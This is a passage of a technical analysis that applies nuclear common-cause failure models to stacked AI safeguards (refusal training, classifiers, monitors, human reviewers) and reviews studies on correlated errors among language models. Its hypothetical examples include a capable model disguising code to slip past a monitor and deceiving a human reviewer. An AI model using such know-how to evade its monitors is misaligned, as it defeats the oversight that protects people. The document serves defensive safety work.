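Multiplying the safeguards' average failure rates, as if they failed independently, gives 0.059³, or about 0.0002, but the safeguards fail together 61 times as often. In the expected counts for 10,000 attempts, nearly all of these joint failures involve the more capable version.

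| Outcome | Less capable version (9,000 attempts) | More capable version (1,000 attempts) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one safeguard fails | 265 | 375 | 640 |
| Exactly two fail | 3 | 375 | 378 |
| All three fail | 0.009 | 125 | 125 |

An investigator who looked into one of the 503 joint failures that involved the more capable version would find no trick or server crash behind it. Each safeguard was weak against that version, and two or three of them happened to fail on the same attempt. If the investigator therefore records every joint failure as a coincidence, β is zero and the model gives 0.0002, which is 61 times too low.

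The alternative is to count every coincidence as a shared event. There are then 1,143 events, and the alpha factors are

α_1 = 0.56, α_2 = 0.33 and α_3 = 0.11.

Joint failures account for about 1,130 of the 1,770 component failures, so β is 0.64, and γ is 0.33. This β is far higher than the 0.05 in the earlier examples. Without the table, a reader might conclude from these values that all three safeguards shared a hidden defect.

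With this way of counting, Q_3 is 0.0125 by construction, which is the right probability. The standard formula adds Q_1³ and 3Q_1Q_2 to allow for separate events that coincide, but the analyst has already counted the coincidences, so the total comes to 0.0133, about 7% too high. The beta-factor model overestimates by more because it assumes that every joint failure involves all three safeguards. It gives 0.64 × 0.059, or about 0.038, three times the true figure.

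Part of the problem is that the rare-event approximation is inaccurate when q is 0.5. For the more capable version alone, the counts give Q_1 = Q_2 = Q_3 = 0.125. The standard formula then gives a probability of 0.174 that all three safeguards fail, when the correct value is 0.125. This 39% overestimate applies to the attempts that produce almost all the break-ins.

### How the dependence disappears

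An analyst who knows which version the attacker is using needs no common-cause parameter, because the three safeguards fail independently within each version. The probability that all three fail is 0.01³ on the less capable version and 0.5³ on the more capable one. The failures become dependent only when the analyst pools attempts from both versions.

The safeguards' failures are dependent because the failure of one is evidence about capability. Before any safeguard is tested, the probability that an attempt uses the more capable version is 0.1. If refusal training fails, that probability rises to 0.05/0.059, or 0.85, so the chance that the classifier also fails rises from 0.059 to about 0.43. If both fail, the attacker is almost certainly using the more capable version, and the monitor fails with probability 0.498. But an analyst who knew from the start that the attempt used the more capable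 version would learn nothing from the first failure, and would put the classifier's failure probability at 0.5 throughout.

The parameters therefore depend on how capability is distributed over the demands, and they can change even if no one modifies the safeguards. In every row of the next table, each safeguard still fails with probability 0.01 on the less capable version and 0.5 on the more capable one. Only the share of attempts that use the more capable version changes.

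| Share of attempts on the more capable version | Q_t | All three fail | Multiple of Q_t³ | β, counting every coincidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.000001 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 1% | 0.015 | 0.0013 | 378 | 0.26 |
| 10% | 0.059 | 0.0125 | 61 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 0.255 | 0.0625 | 3.8 | 0.74 |
| 100% | 0.500 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.75 |

Assuming independence is most misleading when about 1% of attempts use the more capable version. This is a problem for a company that introduces a new model gradually, because testing each safeguard separately over all traffic would show an average failure rate of only 1.5%. The product rule is exact at both ends of the table, where every attempt has the same capability level. The β in the last column still rises steadily to 0.75, in a row where the safeguards are completely independent, because it also counts safeguards that fail together by chance.

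The parameters partly reflect the safeguards, because how much q varies depends on both the spread of capability and how steeply the safeguards weaken as capability rises. But an analyst cannot recover that steepness from β or the alphas, because a small spread of capability with safeguards that weaken steeply can give the same values as a large spread with safeguards that weaken more gradually.

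Knowing θ also removes the dependence only if conditional independence holds, and it may well not, because attempts differ in difficulty as well as in the model they use. Suppose that each safeguard fails with probability 0.9 against skilful attempts and 0.1 against clumsy ones, and that attempts on the more capable version are split equally between the two. The average failure probability is still 0.5, but all three safeguards now fail on 0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 36.5% of attempts, nearly three times the 12.5% that conditional independence implies. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* reports an experiment in which defences around a single fixed model tended to fail on the same requests, which suggests that attempts do vary in this way. An analyst who conditions on capability would still need a common-cause parameter, or a measure of difficulty, to account for the remaining dependence.

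### Capability that varies and capability that nobody has measured

The same arithmetic can describe a different situation. Suppose the company offers only one model, which is newly trained. Its analysts are 90% sure that each safeguard fails against this model with probability 0.01, but they see a 10% chance that the model is much more capable than it looks and that the probability is 0.5. The average failure probability is again 0.059, and the probability that all three safeguards fail on the first attempt is still 0.0125.

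Over 10,000 attempts, the expected number of successful break-ins is about 125 in both situations, but the chance of suffering any differs greatly. With two versions in use, the company is practically certain to suffer at least one. With a single unmeasured model, the probability is only about 11%, because there will almost certainly be no break-ins if the analysts' main guess is right and about 1,250 if it is wrong.

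Nuclear analysts call the second kind of dependence state-of-knowledge correlation (SOKC). Choi's 2017 paper on probabilistic safety assessment (PSA), *How to Treat SOKC Effects in PSA Quantification*, explains that it arises because analysts have the same state of knowledge about the failure parameters of identical or similar components. For example, they may have estimated the failure rates of two valves from the same records. If those records understate one valve's failure rate, they understate the other's by the same amount, even though the valves may fail independently of each other.

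Analysts usually carry such uncertainty through a calculation by drawing a random value for each uncertain parameter, working out the risk, and repeating this many times. In the AI example, an analyst who drew a separate q for each safeguard would get an average of 0.059³, or 0.0002. Drawing one q per round and using it for all three safeguards preserves the correlation and gives an average of 0.0125. In its 2017 guidance on uncertainty in risk assessments, the NRC expects plant operators to include the effect of this correlation or justify leaving it out as negligible. The guidance treats it as part of parameter uncertainty, at the stage where analysts calculate the overall risk.

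This treatment keeps the correlation out of β because testing can quickly remove dependence that comes from not knowing q. If the analysts run ten harmful attempts against one safeguard and it stops all of them, the probability that q is 0.5 drops from 10% to about 0.01%. The probability that all three safeguards fail on the next attempt drops from 0.0125 to about 0.000016, even though the safeguards themselves have not changed. (The calculation assumes that q has only two possible values and that the model behaves in the tests as it will in use.) For the company with two versions, the dependence comes from the mixture of attempts, so testing would measure it more accurately but not remove it.

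An analyst who put both kinds into one β could count the second twice, once in β and again when drawing shared values for the uncertain parameters. The distinction also affects what a joint test can detect. For the company with a single model, a joint test would show independent failures at the true rate. An analyst who had removed the coincidental joint failures would correctly report a β near zero, even though uncertainty before the test had raised the probability of a joint failure 61-fold.

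AI developers probably face both at once. Capability is uncertain before each release, and differs between the models they run side by side.

### A fixed beta while the safeguards weaken

Suppose a company sets β = 0.05 for three safeguards that each fail with probability 0.01, and keeps that β when it releases a more capable model that raises each safeguard's failure probability to 0.2. Suppose also that the capability level is known at each stage and that the safeguards fail independently given that level. The true probability that all three fail is then q³, where q is the failure probability of each safeguard.

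| Calculation | Before, q = 0.01 | After, q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| True value, q³ | 0.000001 | 0.008 |
| β = 0.05, with Q_t left at 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| β = 0.05, with Q_t updated | 0.0005 | 0.017 |
| β = 0, with Q_t updated | 0.000001 | 0.008 |

If the company leaves Q_t at its old value, it understates the risk on the new model by a factor of 16. This understatement comes entirely from the outdated Q_t. With the same β and the new Q_t, the beta-factor model gives 0.05 × 0.2 + (0.95 × 0.2)³ = 0.017, about twice the true value. The company can correct the understatement by testing each safeguard separately against the new model, without any joint tests.

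The fixed β does make the estimate less accurate in the other direction, giving a probability that is too high by a factor of 500 before the release and by a factor of 2 afterwards. O'Connor and Mosleh's *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment* describes the alpha-factor model as using an empirical ratio between independent and common-cause failures. This model behaves the same way. Its shared failures rise twentyfold along with Q_t, whereas the joint failures of conditionally independent safeguards rise 8,000-fold.

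Once Q_t is updated, a fixed β overestimates the risk in this test, but only because the safeguards had no shared cause of failure except capability. Suppose instead that β = 0.05 was correct for the old model because a wording trick defeated all three safeguards on one attempt in 2,000. If the trick is no more common with the new model, the correct β falls to 0.0005/0.2 = 0.0025. The probability that all three fail is then about 0.008, so the estimate of 0.017 is again about twice the true value. But a more capable model might find many more such tricks. If they now defeat all three safeguards on 5% of attempts, while each safeguard still fails on 20% overall, then β is 0.25 and the probability that all three fail is 0.054. The estimate of 0.017 is then about a third of the true value, even though Q_t is up to date.

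Repairing the safeguards can also change the ratio. The study of testing mentioned above examines a trade-off in which debugging makes each program more reliable but may also make the programs less diverse. Retraining a classifier and a monitor on the same newly discovered attacks could have a similar effect. Q_t would fall, but the remaining failures would overlap more, so β would rise.

Fixed ratios produce much larger errors if the analyst measured them over a mixture of capabilities. For example, the two versions together gave β = 0.64 and γ = 0.33. If the company withdraws the more capable version, Q_t falls from 0.059 to 0.01, and separate tests correctly detect the change. But if the analyst keeps the old ratios, the multiple Greek letter model gives a probability of about 0.002 that all three safeguards fail, which is about two thousand times the true value of one in a million. Running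 a joint test once and then updating only Q_t is therefore reasonable when the ratios reflect stable shared causes, but not when they reflect a mix of models that the company keeps changing.

### What the models can represent

The alpha-factor and multiple Greek letter models can completely describe the dependence among three identical safeguards for one distribution of capability, if the analyst reads the models' parameters as a summary of outcomes. Because the safeguards are exchangeable, the probabilities that exactly one, two or three of them fail fully describe their joint behaviour on a demand, and Q_t and two independent ratios contain the same information. In this reading the seven failure events are mutually exclusive. Q_2 is the probability that A and B fail and C does not, and Q_3 is the probability that all three fail.

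This works for any exchangeable group, whatever the source of the dependence. It even covers three safeguards of which exactly one fails on every attempt, a pattern that no shared level of capability could produce. Because it applies so broadly, the parameters do not identify the cause. Troffaes and colleagues note that the basic parameter model might become obsolete if an analyst had enough information to model the separate causes. Capability is one cause an analyst can at least try to measure.

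Fault trees usually need a stronger reading. There the seven events are independent basic events, each of which may or may not happen on a given demand, and the program that evaluates the tree combines them. Not every spread of capability fits this reading. To find the probabilities that would fit, let S_1 be the probability that a given safeguard works, S_2 the probability that a given pair both work, and S_3 the probability that all three work. A safeguard works only if none of the events that include it happens. Writing that condition out for one, two and three safeguards and solving gives

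1 − Q_1 = S_3/S_2, 1 − Q_2 = S_2²/(S_1S_3) and 1 − Q_3 = S_1³S_3/S_2³.

For the two versions of the model, with 10% of attempts on the more capable one, S_1 is 0.941, S_2 is 0.907 and S_3 is 0.886. These give Q_1 = 0.0235, Q_2 = 0.0128 and Q_3 = 0.0111. The Q values differ slightly from the counts because separate events can now coincide, but all three are valid probabilities. A fault tree with these seven basic events would reproduce the dependence exactly.

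If the proportions are reversed, so that 90% of attempts use the more capable version, S_1 becomes 0.549, S_2 becomes 0.323 and S_3 becomes 0.210. The solution then requires a Q_3 of about −0.029, which is impossible for a probability. The shared pair events needed to explain how often two safeguards fail together already produce too many triple failures, so Q_3 has to be negative to offset the excess. The numerical error is small here. If the analyst sets Q_3 to zero and keeps the correct probabilities for single safeguards and pairs, the model gives 0.118 for all three failing, against a true value of 0.1125. But the example shows that independent basic events cannot always reproduce the effect of a shared capability level, even in the situation that should worry a developer most, where the safeguards are weak on most attempts.

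The beta-factor model fits only an extreme case, in which capability either leaves the three safeguards failing independently at some fixed rate or defeats all of them with certainty. High capability then acts exactly like a shared event that fails the whole group, and βQ_t is the probability of that event. At the more moderate q of 0.5, the beta-factor model becomes inaccurate as the company adds identical safeguards. It predicts a floor on the probability that all of them fail, whereas under conditional independence that probability keeps falling, from 0.0125 with three safeguards to 0.00625 with four and about 0.0001 with ten. Each added safeguard roughly halves the risk, compared with a seventeenfold reduction if the safeguards were fully independent.

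None of these representations stays valid when capability changes. The three probabilities summarise one distribution of q(θ), and a new model or a different mix of users changes that distribution. The parameters can change greatly even without any mixture. If an analyst counts every coincidence as a shared event, α_3 is about 0.00003 when each of the three safeguards fails independently with probability 0.01, and about 0.016 when that probability is 0.2, nearly 500 times as much. No fixed set of alphas or Greek letters can match both cases, so the analyst has to make the parameters functions of θ or estimate them again for each new model.

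## Safeguards that are not identical

The calculations so far have used the same failure probability for every safeguard, but real safeguards probably differ. Suppose the company adds a human reviewer, who must approve any code before the model can run it on an outside network. Leaving refusal training aside, suppose the classifier fails on harmful attempts with probability 0.3, the monitor with probability 0.1 and the reviewer with probability 0.02. If they fail independently, all three fail with probability 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.0006. The common-cause models use a single Q_t for all the safeguards, and the natural choice is the average, 0.14. Cubing that gives 0.0027, so the symmetric calculation is 4.6 times too high even before shared causes are included.

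The shared causes probably also differ from pair to pair. The classifier and the monitor are both AI models, and their developers may have trained them on overlapping sets of attacks. The reviewer has had no such training but may rely on the monitor's summary of a long log. A single Q_2 for all three pairs cannot represent these differences. Without the symmetry assumption, the analyst needs a separate probability for each failure event: seven for three safeguards, fifteen for four, and thirty-one for five.

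In *Feasibility Study of Developing Alternative Common-Cause Failure Model for Event Assessment*, Ma, Knudsen and colleagues (2021) compared two possible replacements for the alpha-factor model in the NRC's nuclear plant models. The general dependency model uses a Bayesian network and can handle components of different kinds. The partial alpha factor model estimates a separate set of alphas for each coupling factor and weights each set by the share of failures that could spread through that factor. It then adds up the weighted sets for only the factors that the component group shares. Ma and colleagues judged the two models on data, software and ease of use, and preferred the partial alpha factor model.

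The partial alpha factor model would help less with the safeguards, because it keeps the symmetry within a group. Suppose half of all failure events could spread through shared training data, and 4% of those do, defeating exactly two safeguards. This adds 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02 to α_2. The model then divides α_2 equally among the three pairs, so two-thirds of the addition goes to pairs that include the reviewer, whom the training data cannot affect. An analyst could instead put the classifier and monitor in one group and the monitor and reviewer in another, but the monitor would then belong to both. *Common-Cause Component Group Modeling Issues in Probabilistic Risk Assess*, a conference paper on nuclear practice, lists modelling multiple groups among the remaining problems.

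### Does nuclear experience with diverse components carry over?

Section 5.4.6 of NUREG/CR-5485 covers asymmetric groups and states that shared events rarely affect diverse components. If the same were true of AI safeguards, an analyst could treat the classifier, the monitor and the reviewer as nearly independent, and their asymmetry would hardly matter.

Diversity probably works in a power plant by removing coupling factors. Two pumps of different makes, in different rooms and with different maintenance crews, share little that would let one cause stop both. The same should be true of some weaknesses of AI safeguards. If the company buys its classifier and its monitor from developers who use different training data, a gap in the attacks covered by one developer's data is less likely to affect both safeguards.

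Safeguards that differ in training and construction still guard the same model, whose work may become too subtle for any of them. Unlike pumps, they also face attackers who can adapt each attempt to whatever stopped the last one. Evidence from software, which fails through design mistakes as AI safeguards often do, is less encouraging. Littlewood writes of "overwhelming evidence" that giving programs different designs does not ensure that they fail independently. The nuclear experience is therefore a reason to expect fewer shared failures from differences in training and construction, but it provides little evidence about whether those differences help as the model becomes more capable.

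### When each safeguard has its own threshold

Suppose the company runs several versions of its model, so capability varies between attempts. Each safeguard works perfectly up to some threshold of capability and always fails above it. If 30% of attempts exceed the classifier's threshold, 10% exceed the monitor's, and 2% exceed the reviewer's, then any attempt that gets past the reviewer also gets past the other two. All three therefore fail with probability 0.02, about 33 times the 0.0006 that independence would give.

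Only three of the seven failure events can happen in this case. A symmetric model with the correct overall frequencies of single, double and triple failures would spread those frequencies over all seven.

| Safeguards that fail | With ordered thresholds | In a symmetric model |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 0.20 | 0.067 |
| Monitor only | 0 | 0.067 |
| Reviewer only | 0 | 0.067 |
| Classifier and monitor | 0.08 | 0.027 |
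| Classifier and reviewer | 0 | 0.027 |
| Monitor and reviewer | 0 | 0.027 |
| All three | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The symmetric model gives the right probability that all three fail, but it goes wrong as soon as the company considers a change. According to the model, removing any one safeguard would raise the probability of a break-in from 0.02 to 0.047. In fact, removing the classifier or the monitor would leave it at 0.02, while removing the reviewer would raise it to 0.10. The same is true of improvements. Under independence, halving any safeguard's failure probability would halve the risk, whereas with ordered thresholds only an improvement to the reviewer helps. (The classifier may still be worth keeping, because it spares the reviewer 70% of the harmful attempts, and a reviewer with too much to read would presumably miss more.)

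It is also unclear which failure probability a common-cause fraction should be measured against. The whole group fails together with probability 0.02, which is 14% of the average safeguard's failure probability of 0.14, 7% of the classifier's, 20% of the monitor's and 100% of the reviewer's. If an analyst measured the fraction against the average and then multiplied it by the reviewer's failure probability, the estimate for the whole group failing would be 0.003, seven times too low. Measuring it against the reviewer's failure probability and multiplying by the average would give 0.14, seven times too high.

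Measured against the average safeguard, the fraction cannot exceed 0.14, because the three safeguards cannot all fail more often than the reviewer, the strongest of them, does. This maximum looks modest beside the figures for redundant hardware, where Littlewood cites a 1981 study that claimed some data for beta factors between 0.07 and 0.4. The fraction is 1 when measured against the strongest safeguard, which gives a much better idea of how dependent the safeguards are.

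The fraction can also rise when a safeguard improves. If the company retrains the classifier until it fails on only 10% of attempts, the average failure probability drops to 0.073 and the whole-group fraction almost doubles to 0.27, although the same number of attempts defeat all three safeguards. Littlewood raises the possibility that making single components of redundant systems more reliable might leave their common failures untouched, so that β rises as the components improve. He found little hard evidence either way.

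No real safeguard has a perfectly sharp threshold. Suppose each one still stops a fifth of the attempts above its threshold, independently of the others. All three then fail together with probability 0.02 × 0.8³ = 0.0102. This is still 33 times the product of their separate failure probabilities, because those have fallen too, to 0.24, 0.08 and 0.016. But the classifier and the monitor now stop 36% of the attempts that defeat the reviewer, whereas with sharp thresholds they stopped none.

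The example also assumes that a single number can represent everything that makes an attempt hard to stop. If getting past the monitor takes skill at disguising code and getting past the reviewer takes skill at deceiving people, an attempt could fool the reviewer and still be caught by the monitor.

### When safeguards have different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 that separately written programs fail together more often than independence predicts. Littlewood and Miller's *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989) extended the 1985 model to development teams that have to use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. It showed that this diversity lowers the probability that several programs fail together, and that the 1985 result need not hold for such programs.

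For two safeguards A and B, let q_A and q_B be their failure probabilities on a given demand, and suppose that on that demand they fail independently. Averaging over all demands gives

P(both fail) = E[q_A q_B] = E[q_A] × E[q_B] + Cov(q_A, q_B).

The last term is the covariance, which is positive if the demands that are hard for A tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. When it is negative, the two safeguards fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. For identical safeguards, the covariance becomes a variance, which cannot be negative, and the formula reduces to Eckhardt and Lee's result.

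Ordered thresholds are the opposite extreme. The classifier and the monitor have a covariance of 0.10 − 0.03 = 0.07, the largest possible given their failure probabilities. The safeguards work differently in both cases, so a difference in design does not show whether the dependence is positive or negative.

Shared capability can hide the benefit of safeguards having different weaknesses. Suppose half of the attempts rely on disguised code, which is harder for the monitor to catch, and half rely on deceiving the reviewer. As in the earlier example, 90% of attempts use a less capable version of the model, and each safeguard fails on 1% of these on average. The other 10% use a more capable version, and each safeguard fails on half of these.

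| Version and method | Share of attempts | Monitor fails | Reviewer fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less capable, disguised code | 45% | 0.019 | 0.001 | 0.000019 |
| Less capable, deception | 45% | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.000019 |
| More capable, disguised code | 5% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| More capable, deception | 5% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| All attempts | 100% | 0.059 | 0.059 | 0.0090 |

Against each version, the two safeguards fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Both fail on 0.0019% of attempts by the less capable version, compared with 0.01% under independence, and on 9% of attempts by the more capable version, compared with 25%. Over all attempts, however, both fail 0.90% of the time, which is 2.6 times the 0.35% expected under independence. The covariance between failures is negative within each version but positive overall, because both safeguards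 are much weaker against the more capable version.

Even so, it helps that the monitor and the reviewer have different weaknesses. Two monitors of the same kind, failing independently on any given demand, would both fail with probability 0.041, more than four times as often as the monitor and the reviewer. The covariance need not be negative for a mixed pair to have this advantage. Since (q_A − q_B)² cannot be negative, q_A q_B is at most the average of q_A² and q_B², so a mixed pair never fails together more often than the average of two A's and two B's. Littlewood thinks the covariance is probably not negative in practice, but stresses that identical components are still the worst case. Because the comparison is with an average, a second copy of a good safeguard can still be better than a different but poor one. If A fails on every kind of demand with probability 0.1 and B with probability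 0.5, two A's both fail 1% of the time and the mixed pair 5%.

To claim that its safeguards fail together less often than independent ones would, a company would have to show that they fail independently on any given demand, and that the demands hard for one are easy for the other over the mix they will actually face. That mix can change, for example if the more capable version learns to disguise its code and deceive the reviewer in the same attempt. On such an attempt, each safeguard may fail with probability 0.9, and both together with probability 0.81.

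Negative covariance is also harder to achieve with more safeguards. The average correlation between pairs cannot be below −1/2 for three safeguards or −1/3 for four, because two safeguards that are both strong where a third is weak tend to be strong in the same places.

Littlewood gives a hardware example of how such differences arise. If two manufacturers test their products under different kinds of stress, each weeds out different weak components, so the components that reach customers resist different stresses. By analogy, a developer could have one team attack the classifier and another team use different methods to attack the monitor. Littlewood also warns that forcing teams to work differently requires more high-level design decisions, which could introduce new shared mistakes.

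### A vote among three language models

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, November 2026) applies a beta factor to unequal AI systems, though for a different purpose. It examines software that reads a European Chemicals Agency web page and returns the official hazard statements for a substance. Three language models read the same page, and the software keeps each statement that a majority report.

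The study measures the shared fraction against the strongest model. If q_min is that model's failure probability and g is the shared fraction, a shared event defeats all three models with probability

q_c = g × q_min.

Otherwise each model i fails independently with probability (q_i − q_c)/(1 − q_c), which keeps its total failure probability at q_i. (The study's symbol for g is γ, which is different from the γ of the multiple Greek letter model.) In the threshold example, g = 1 gives the correct probability, 0.02, that all three safeguards fail.

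The formula is less accurate for pairs of safeguards. With g = 1, it gives a probability of 0.043 that the classifier and the monitor both fail, but the true figure is 0.10. The shared events can account only for failures that the strongest safeguard also suffers, so the formula omits any further overlap between the two weaker ones. This would not matter in a stack where any safeguard can stop the harm, but it matters in a majority vote, where two wrong models can outvote a correct one.

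Tunctürk and colleagues submitted each of nine substances ten times to each of three models, GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-3B. They excluded three of the 270 calls because of server errors. An answer counted as correct only if it contained exactly the hazard statements listed for the substance. No model failed on the two substances with a single hazard statement. On the seven with more than one, GPT-5-mini failed in none of 70 runs, Gemini in 7 of 69 and Qwen in 30 of 70.

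The study turned these counts into ranges for the failure probability per demand, assuming that 80% of demands concern substances with several statements. Each range covers the averages from many priors and does not include sampling error.

| System | Range for the failure probability |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini alone | 0.0005–0.0361 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash alone | 0.0822–0.1263 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B alone | 0.3390–0.3769 |
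| Majority vote, calculated from the separate results | 0.0357–0.0620 |
| Majority vote, from the observed votes | 0.0120–0.0499 |

Voting was much better than relying on the weakest model but not clearly better than using GPT-5-mini alone. The calculated ranges assume no shared failures and a 0.1% chance that the voting step fails. Tunctürk and colleagues then varied both assumptions.

| Shared fraction g | Voting step never fails | Fails on 1% of demands | Fails on 5% | Fails on 10% |
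|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0347–0.0611 | 0.0443–0.0705 | 0.0830–0.1080 | 0.1312–0.1550 |
| 0.5 | 0.0348–0.0654 | 0.0445–0.0748 | 0.0831–0.1121 | 0.1313–0.1589 |
| 1 | 0.0349–0.0714 | 0.0446–0.0807 | 0.0832–0.1178 | 0.1314–0.1642 |

The shared fraction makes little difference, but a voting step that fails on 5% of demands removes most of the vote's advantage over Gemini. A stack of safeguards has a similar weak point in the mechanism that carries out blocks or halts sessions. If that mechanism fails, it doesn't matter how many safeguards raised the alarm, so its failure needs its own event in the fault tree.

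Dependence may still matter even though g has little effect here. GPT-5-mini hardly ever failed, so even if all of its failure probability were shared with the other models, the shared part would be small. The vote fails mainly when Gemini and Qwen are both wrong, and the formula treats nearly all of that overlap as chance. If every Gemini failure had coincided with a Qwen failure, the vote's failure probability, estimated from the raw counts, would be about 0.8 × 7/69 = 0.081, which is above the whole range in the first column.

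In the experiment, Gemini and Qwen never failed on the same run, although about three such runs would be expected if their failures were independent. This looks like the negative covariance that Littlewood and Miller described, but the evidence is very weak. All of Gemini's failures came from one substance and all of Qwen's from three others. With seven substances, the probability of no overlap by chance is 4/7. The only wrong vote came from a case that the calculation left out. A server error removed Gemini's answer, and Qwen, one of the two remaining models, omitted a statement.

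Repeated runs on the same substance are not independent evidence either, so the effective sample size lies between 9 and 267. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted substances instead of runs, the range for GPT-5-mini widened to 0.004–0.335 and the calculated range for the vote to 0.048–0.407, too wide to tell the two apart. The substances were not a random sample, and some of the models' classifications may have come from training data instead of the page. The values of g were assumed, and Tunctürk and colleagues suggest estimating g from the pattern of disagreement between the models on new demands.

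## Measured evidence on AI models and safeguards failing together

Most of the failure rates in the examples so far were invented. Real measurements exist, but they bear on three different claims:

1. AI models make the same errors.
2. Their errors become more alike as the models improve.
3. Safeguards weaken as the model they guard improves.

The third claim is the premise about capability. The first two matter because a classifier or a monitor is usually an AI model itself, so errors that models share can become failures that safeguards share. But applied to safeguards, the second claim is about improvements in the classifier and the monitor, whereas θ is the capability of the model they guard, and a developer could raise either without the other. There is plenty of evidence for the first claim and very little for the third.

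### The same errors in code and in judgements

In 1986, Knight and Leveson compared 27 programs written independently to the same specification and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. Ghanem (2026) reports in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that researchers repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in two 2026 preprints and again found many shared failures.

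Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested the first claim on a larger scale in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had 12 language models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five programming languages, and kept the programs that passed three basic tests. For each pair of programs, they compared the number of further tests that both failed with the number expected by chance. For example, if two programs each fail two of ten tests, chance gives an average of 0.4 joint failures.

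On ordinary inputs, the overlap averaged about two standard deviations above chance, and about two-thirds of pairs overlapped significantly more than chance would explain. The overlap was greater on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows. A majority vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. The share fell to 24% when all five programs came from the same model.

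AI judges, which are models that evaluate text, do work closer to that of a classifier or a monitor. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine judges from seven model families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 human annotators as correct. Individual judges erred on 28% to 36% of the pairs. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single judge (71.8%). All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors at the average rate of 32.5% would produce about one such pair in 25,000.

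Kohli summarises the overlap with a formula from survey statistics. If *n* judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With nine judges and a measured ρ of 0.391, this comes to 2.18. However many judges of the same kind Kohli added, they would never be worth more than 1/ρ, or about 2.6.

Some of these "errors" are disagreements with a divided panel of people, because Kohli deliberately included many ambiguous pairs. But ambiguity doesn't explain much of the overlap. Kohli sorted the pairs by how much the annotators disagreed and let each judge's error rate differ between the groups. This accounted for only 7% of the gap between 94% and 72%, or 13.5% with finer groups. In the cases where every judge was wrong, half of the mistakes came from seeing a contradiction where there was none, which looks more like shared bias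 than shared difficulty. Most of the dependence may therefore remain after an analyst conditions on a reasonable measure of difficulty, and the same could happen with a measure of capability.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a weaker effect among ten judges with publicly available weights, which together were worth about 3.5 independent judges. Changing the model family or prompt style did not remove the shared errors. Two judges that differed only in their random training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Buying safeguards from different developers therefore probably helps, but far less than the product rule implies.

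These studies all support the first claim, and they are much larger than the three-model vote on hazard statements, in which two of the models never failed on the same run. None of these studies involved an attacker or a harmful request. The experiment in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* is still the measurement closest to safeguards, and in it defences around one fixed model tended to fail on the same requests. Ghanem hypothesises that models from a shared source will fail together when one writes software, another defends it and a third tests it, but notes that nobody has yet measured this directly across all three roles.

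### Questions that defeated all 67 models

When each safeguard in a stack can stop an attack on its own, the stack fails only if every safeguard fails, and the average correlation between pairs of safeguards does not determine how often that happens. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, June 2026) directly measured how often AI models all answer the same question wrong. Chen collected answers from 67 models made by 21 developers, from the strongest available to small and cheap ones, and graded them automatically. The main results come from 330 competition mathematics problems in the MATH-500 benchmark.

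All 67 models were wrong on 17 of the 330 problems (5.2%, 95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%). Even if each model got half of the problems wrong, independent errors would almost never make all 67 fail on the same problem. If the models were reviewers and the problems were harmful attempts, about one attempt in twenty would get past all 67 reviewers.

Chen calls this all-wrong rate β, but it differs from the beta factor, which is a fraction of a component's failure probability. Dividing the all-wrong rate by the best model's failure rate gives something like a beta factor. The best model got 16.4% of the problems wrong, so about 31% of its failures were on problems that every other model also got wrong.

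Chen then asked whether a model with one shared variable could have predicted the 5.2%. In this one-factor model, each problem has a difficulty drawn from a bell curve, each AI model adds its own random variation, and an AI model errs when the sum passes a threshold. Errors are independent once the difficulty is fixed, as failures are for safeguards that share a capability level and are otherwise independent. Chen fitted the one-factor model to the average correlation between pairs of AI models. It predicted that all 67 would be wrong on 2.1% of the problems, or about 7, but all 67 were wrong on 17. The observed rate was about 2.5 times the prediction, with a 90% interval of 1.7 to 3.4.

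Chen's prediction depends heavily on which correlation is used to fit the bell curve. The results are all either right or wrong, and the correlation between them (0.53 on average) is lower than the correlation between the underlying continuous scores (0.78), which is the correct input for the bell curve. An earlier version of the analysis used the lower figure, which made the shortfall look 32-fold. Using a separate correlation for every pair of models instead of the average raised the corrected prediction only to 2.3%.

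#### How far to trust the shortfall

The shortfall arises because about ten more problems than expected were marked wrong for all 67 models. A faulty reference answer, or an automatic grader that rejects a correct answer because of its format, would make every model look wrong, so ten such faults would be enough to explain the shortfall. The best model's score of only 83.6% gives some reason to suspect them, because Chen elsewhere groups MATH-500 with benchmarks that the best models have nearly solved.

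But similar shortfalls appeared in other tests. On 63 hard programming problems, which Chen graded very differently, by running the code, all 18 models tested failed on five. That is about three times the number predicted, though the interval for the ratio was wide (1.5 to 6.2). On a harder set of mathematics problems, the shortfall was about eightfold, but Chen attributes most of the difference from MATH-500 to a lower fitted correlation rather than to more frequent joint errors.

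The form of the question also made a large difference. Of 130 multiple-choice science questions, there were none that all the models got wrong. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 of them, there were ten that all the models got wrong. One explanation is that, in a large group, at least one model will usually guess right when there are only a few options. A monitor that can only allow or block also has few options, but this doesn't guarantee that at least one monitor will guess right. Kohli's nine judges had only three options, and all nine still chose wrongly on 5% of the sentence pairs.

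#### What the shortfall implies for one shared variable

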